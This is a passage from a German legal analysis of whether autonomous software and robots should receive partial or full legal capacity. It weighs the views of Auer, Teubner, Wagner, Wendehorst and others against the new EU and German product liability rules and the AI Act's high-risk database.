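Auer published *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), a reply to Teubner's 2019 text, on the day that text appeared. She considers partial legal capacity for software neither necessary nor suitable.

Auer argues that partial legal capacity is unnecessary because responsibility does not depend on legal status. Product liability applies to manufacturers whatever their legal form, and victims can claim even though the production process has no legal status of its own. Courts and legislators can deal with software through stricter duties of care and rules that place the burden of proof on the side that controls the risk. Auer also denies that every uncompensated loss is a defect in the law, since contract and tort law deliberately leave many accidental losses with the people who suffer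 them.

Auer's doubts about suitability begin with the agency analogy. An agent makes its own declaration, and the dispute is over whether a program can do so. Teubner relies on the case law, which judges awareness of making a declaration by objective social norms. Auer answers that such norms do not yet show that anyone understands a program's output as the program's own declaration, so the analogy is circular.

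Auer also argues from the purpose of section 179. Liability discourages agents from exceeding their authority because they do not want to pay, but a program has no such motive, even if it holds (perhaps fictitious) capital. She would instead program it to stay within its authority from the start.

This is convincing for the oak order, since the furniture maker could have blocked every order above 20,000 euros. It is less convincing for a vague authority, such as permission to buy at reasonable prices, which nobody can turn into a simple cut-off. She also does not address a second purpose of Section 179, which is to compensate the other party. Money in the program's account would help the sawmill whether or not the program responded to incentives, and the furniture maker, having paid it in, would have a reason to set better limits. But if the furniture maker both provides the money and takes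 the precautions, the law can make it liable directly. Her objection that the status is unnecessary is therefore stronger than her objection that it cannot work.

Bora (2019), a sociologist of law, supports Teubner from outside legal doctrine. In *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, he finds the three forms of partial subjectivity highly plausible. He notes that programmer and operator may each have observed every duty of care, so that neither is responsible. In his view, communication itself produces the addresses to which people attribute statements, and such an address need not be a human being with a will. The law could therefore attribute a declaration to software. This does not settle who would have to pay, and Bora leaves the legal details to lawyers.

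### The boundary between humans and machines

The historical part of Forster and Rieder's article shows that non-human defendants are not new. Greek courts tried animals, and on Thasos the relatives of a man killed by a falling column brought proceedings against the column. In Asia Minor, landowners sued a river that had flooded their fields. The river lost, and the fine came out of the ferry tolls, so people still had to supply the money.

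Roman law had largely abandoned such proceedings. It also offers an uncomfortable parallel to Schirmer's servant. Roman slaves were things in law and had no assets of their own. If a slave caused damage, the owner could either pay compensation or hand the slave over to the victim. Roman law therefore held masters liable for servants who made their own decisions, without giving those servants legal capacity. The comparison needs care because the law treated human beings this way, but it does weaken the argument that a servant's function requires legal capacity.

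Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects human dignity. Forster and Rieder report that some scholars conclude from it that only human beings can be subjects in the full sense, while others read it only as a ban on treating human beings as objects. Forster and Rieder find the second position persuasive enough to hold that a legal status for robots would not be unconstitutional as such. They note that the Federal Constitutional Court has granted fundamental rights even to foundations, which have no members. Although they support an electronic person, they end by warning that it would affect the ideal of the human being on which the legal system rests, and that the boundary between human and machine should remain constitutive.

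Schirmer's status avoids much of this concern because it does not place robots on the same level as people. But full personality may not set the trap he fears, since German law readily withholds rights from companies. A GmbH is a full juristic person, yet it cannot marry, and under Article 19(3) of the Basic Law it has fundamental rights only so far as their nature allows. A limited status can also be expanded later, as the legislature did with the civil-law partnership's capacity.

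Mocanu applies the "bundle theory" of legal personhood to partial legal capacity and treats it as a possible answer that needs some theoretical adjustment. The theory divides personhood into separate elements, such as owning property, suing or being liable, and an entity can hold some without the rest. This fits Schirmer's demand that each right have its own justification. But it also removes his sharp contrast between personality, which he considers moral, and partial capacity, which he considers functional. A program with the power to conclude contracts would already hold a small part of the bundle. Ownership would be another part, and the sawmill's unpaid 15,000 euros are a reason to add it only if neither the furniture maker nor an insurer has to pay instead.

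## Has the law dealt with the problem without making robots legal persons?

The law has largely dealt with injuries and damage to private property. EU and German legislators have extended manufacturers' liability, and no EU or German statute gives a robot legal capacity. But the new rules exclude some kinds of loss and do not address contracts that programs conclude.

### Why makers and operators should pay

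Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law in Berlin, is a leading advocate of this approach. In slides on care robots for the German Ethics Council, Wagner (2019) notes that no provision of the BGB attributes a robot's "behaviour" to the person who uses it. Section 831 covers human assistants, section 31 the representatives of an association, and section 833 animals. Wagner rejects an analogy to animals but considers one to section 831, which would treat the robot as a "digital" assistant. Without that analogy, a nursing home is liable only for its own carelessness. It must test the robot extensively, instruct the residents in detail, and maintain and supervise the machine.

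Wagner treats the robot's direct liability as a separate option. His main objection to it, developed in the essay *Robot, Inc.* (2019), concerns incentives. Like Auer, he argues that the threat of having to pay does not influence a machine. The maker decides how safe the robot is, but if the robot is the debtor, the maker and the user do not have to pay for damage that exceeds its limited assets, and some victims receive less than they lost.

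Suppose that one in 100 delivery robots causes an accident costing 80,000 euros, an average of 800 euros per robot. A better sensor costs 300 euros and would halve the number of accidents. A maker that pays for all damage saves 400 euros per robot by installing the sensor, so it will do so. Now suppose that the robot is the only debtor, and that the maker has put 50,000 euros into the robot's liability assets and gets back whatever is left. The maker then loses an average of 500 euros per robot. The sensor saves only 250 euros, so it is no longer worth installing.

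Supporters of an electronic person can respond by proposing larger assets or compulsory insurance. If the premium falls by 400 euros for robots with the sensor, the maker will install it. But that incentive comes from the premium the maker pays, not from the robot's legal status.

Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna, also rejects the electronic person in *Ist der Roboter haftbar?* (2020), an article for the magazine *Forschung & Lehre*. She fears that treating machines like human beings, even in a few respects, would encourage ethically questionable confusion. Since an electronic person would need its own assets to cover liability, she considers the "e-GmbH" mentioned earlier the more obvious choice, but does not recommend that either. She expects strict liability and compulsory insurance to achieve the desired results much more easily.

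Wendehorst also thinks many supposed gaps are smaller than they look. If a robot mower runs over a child's foot, the child may still have a claim even if the software's behaviour was unpredictable. Nobody may use a dangerous machine with unpredictable behaviour near children's feet, so whoever did so is usually liable for that decision. This argument is convincing for a mower, whose blades are an obvious danger, but less so for the transport robot in the nursing home, which the home had good reason to consider safe. Wendehorst sees the real difficulties in tracing a cause through networked devices, in classifying updates, and in new kinds of damage, for instance to privacy.

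Self-driving cars raise a different issue, because keeper liability already gives the victim someone who must compensate them. Wendehorst describes the remaining dispute as one of fairness, since keepers pay the insurance premiums while makers will probably cause most of the accidents. In *Die Zukunft am Steuer* (2025), Delventhal examines how far keeper liability covers the particular risks of self-learning vehicles, including training errors, faulty external data and weak IT security.

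### The new product liability law

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 replaces a directive from 1985. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) is the German government's bill to implement it. According to the bill's explanatory text, the implementation deadline is 9 December 2026, and the many changes call for a complete redraft of the Product Liability Act of 1989. The first reading took place on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced the final vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirms that the Bundestag passed the act that week.

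The new act applies from 9 December 2026, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. The 1989 act is therefore still in force as of 6 December, and it will continue to govern products that came onto the market before the change. A robot sold in 2025 will normally remain under the old rules even if it injures somebody in 2028.

Both acts make the manufacturer liable without fault, but only if the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. Under the old act, lawyers disputed whether software without a physical carrier was a product. Under the new one, software, including AI systems, is a product however the supplier delivers it. Source code alone is not a product, and free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the German medical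 technology association, adds that the reform abolishes the upper limits on liability. The old limit for personal injuries from one product or defect was 85 million euros.

Under the directive, a court assessing a defect must also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after its release. A maker cannot escape liability by showing that the product was sound on delivery if the defect comes from a later update under the maker's control, or from the lack of a necessary safety update.

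Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

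The new rules would considerably help the visitor in the nursing home, who would not have to find an error in the robot's software. It might be enough that a transport robot drove into a person in a corridor, since that looks like an obvious malfunction. A standard example of the responsibility gap could thus become an ordinary claim against the maker, or against the importer if the maker is outside the EU. It is still unclear how generous the courts will be, and Nicolas expects the first judgments to show when software errors lead to compensation.

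A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, failed. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, and it would also have helped people sue operators. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The proposal included neither strict liability nor legal personality for AI systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Without the directive, someone who sues the nursing home for negligence gets no help from EU law in proving the claim.

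### The EU database and Beck's register

The EU has also decided to create a register, though for a different purpose. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires the Commission to set up and maintain a public database of high-risk AI systems. The database covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and certain kinds of biometric identification.

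The provider, who develops the system or markets it under its own name, must register itself and the system before the system comes onto the market. Public authorities that use such a system must also register, but private users need not. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, for example, the supplier must register the product, but the bank does not have to register its use.

An entry contains the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, and a short description of its data and operating logic. It also shows whether the system is still on the market and in which member states. Most entries are public, but those for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the authorities can see. Systems used in critical infrastructure are listed in national registers.

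The duty to register was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duty now has no practical effect until 2 December 2027, the new date for the systems in Annex III. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, but the database does not cover these systems.

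| | Beck's register | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of an entry | An electronic person | An AI system and its provider, or its use by a public authority |
| Who registers | Left open | Providers and public authorities |
| Content | Specified details, which Beck does not list | Contact details, purpose, operating logic, market status |
| Public access | Comparable to the commercial register | Mostly public, with a closed section |
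| Legal capacity | Part of the same model | None |
| Liability assets | Programmers, makers, sellers and users contribute | None |

The database also avoids part of the problem of identifying software, because the provider registers a system rather than each copy. This is enough for supervision but is a drawback for compensation, since an entry does not show which company was operating the copy that caused the damage. A provider that fails to register a system faces a fine, but the system's legal position does not change.

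Neither the delivery robot nor the program that ordered the oak would normally be in the database, because delivering parcels and buying timber are not uses listed in Annex III. The EU chose the systems mainly for the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas Beck's register is for machines that take part in legal dealings. A recruitment program can seriously endanger fundamental rights without ever signing a contract or physically injuring anyone.

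### Harm without a defect

Makers are not liable under product liability law if their product was as safe as people could expect. A robot may be safer than any human porter and still injure somebody once in a million journeys. The directive also exempts makers if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. In either case the victim has to rely on a negligence claim against the operator, who may not have been negligent.

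The directive excludes property that the owner uses only for professional purposes, such as the window and stock of the shop in the earlier example. The shopkeeper therefore could not claim under the new act, even if the delivery robot had been defective. The maker and the delivery company could still be liable under the BGB's general rule on fault, but only for a breach of duty.

Linardatos's "one-stop shop" would help the shopkeeper only if the statute made the electronic person liable even without a defect or fault. A legislature willing to do that could apply the same rule to the delivery company. The liability Teubner proposes for a program's unlawful conduct would fall on the operator anyway.

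Zech (2020) regards strict liability as a useful way to steer technology under uncertainty, for instance while knowledge about how to explain learning systems is still limited. Legislators do not have to know which precautions are best, because whoever pays for the accidents has a reason to find out. The new German act follows this approach only partly, since it still requires a defect. The directive also does not oblige makers to take out insurance, so a victim may win a case against a bankrupt maker. Compulsory liability assets would help such victims, but so would compulsory insurance for the maker.

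### Purely financial loss

When an error costs people money without injuring them or damaging their property, the directive does not cover the loss, and section 823(1) BGB generally doesn't either. Wendehorst gives an example of the unequal treatment that Teubner criticises: a bank is liable for an employee's careless credit check, but on the prevailing view not for a mistake by software that it bought from a recognised supplier and supervised properly.

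Wendehorst doubts that this difference is acceptable. She thinks the better arguments favour applying section 278, the rule on human assistants, by analogy to highly autonomous machines. Teubner wants the same result but thinks it requires partial legal capacity. The case for capacity is weak here, because section 278 is meant to make the bank answer for how it performs its contracts, and the customer does not need the software as a second debtor.

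The analogy does not help people who have no contract with the operator. For example, a faulty trading program might briefly drive down the price of a share, and an unconnected investor might sell at a loss. German law denies most claims for such losses even when a human trader causes them, partly because the number of claimants could be enormous. That reason would still apply if the program were a legal person and claims were paid from its liability assets, as supporters could propose.

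### Contracts made by programs

Product liability law does not determine who must pay for the oak that the purchasing program ordered. Under the prevailing view, the order binds the furniture maker, though Wendehorst notes that scholars give different reasons. One approach Hawighorst examines treats the order like a blank declaration (Blanketterklärung). Someone who signs an empty order form and hands it to someone else to complete is generally bound by what that person writes, even if it goes against their agreement. If courts took this approach, the furniture maker would be bound even if the order exceeded its internal spending limit.

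This gives the sawmill a solvent buyer without changing the program's legal status. Supporters of partial legal capacity reply that the construction is a fiction, because the furniture maker never formed an intention about this order. Kleiner's electronic person may describe the event more accurately, but the sawmill would again depend on the program's assets for payment.

Rules that depend on what a party knew or intended are harder to apply. Wendehorst describes a pricing algorithm that learns from data that people will pay far more in circumstances typical of an emergency. A human trader who deliberately exploits someone in an emergency commits usury, and the contract is void, but the company using the algorithm may know nothing about the pattern. Wendehorst suggests that the legislature may have to write parallel rules for such cases. For rules on knowledge, she proposes turning duties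 of care into programming requirements and, in the long term, relying more on which party's sphere a risk belongs to.

Making a pricing algorithm an electronic person would let a court examine the algorithm's "knowledge" separately from the company's, but the court would still need a test for what the algorithm knows. Once it had that test, it could attribute that knowledge to the company directly.

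### Why the electronic person still has supporters

The reform of product liability has not ended discussion of the electronic person. Hawighorst's book, a Tübingen dissertation that considers literature up to July 2025, examines the responsibility gap in contract formation, contractual liability and non-contractual liability, and asks in each case whether an electronic person is necessary. She then turns to reasons that do not depend on such a gap.

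One argument for a single legal status is that it would avoid "Insellösungen", isolated solutions for each area of law. Without it, the gaps described above would need a strict liability rule for harm without a defect, an analogy to section 278 for the bank, and a theory of declarations for the sawmill. A single status might be easier to understand and would not need revision every time programs took on a new task. Beck makes a similar argument for a general status, and it is probably the best one that supporters have left. However, the status would need its own rules on attribution, representation, assets and insolvency, and writing them would be a larger task for a legislature than closing the three gaps.

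Hawighorst also considers the advantages of a system that can act and be liable in its own name, the economic effects, and how people perceive AI that deals with them directly. She limits the possible legal subjects to autonomous systems in this "front end" role and sees no moral need to give them protective rights. Her design also covers the role of humans in representing the system.

Any law that creates such a status must also define which systems hold it. Hawighorst takes the AI Act's definition of an AI system as a starting point but criticises its vagueness. Ordinary software also turns inputs into outputs, and the definition does not require a system to adapt after its release. The remaining criterion is operation with "varying" degrees of autonomy, but ordinary software can also work to some extent without human help. In a safety law, a vague boundary may make some companies take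 precautions they could have avoided. If the same boundary determined legal capacity, a seller might not know whether the program on the other side was a party to the contract or merely the buyer's tool.
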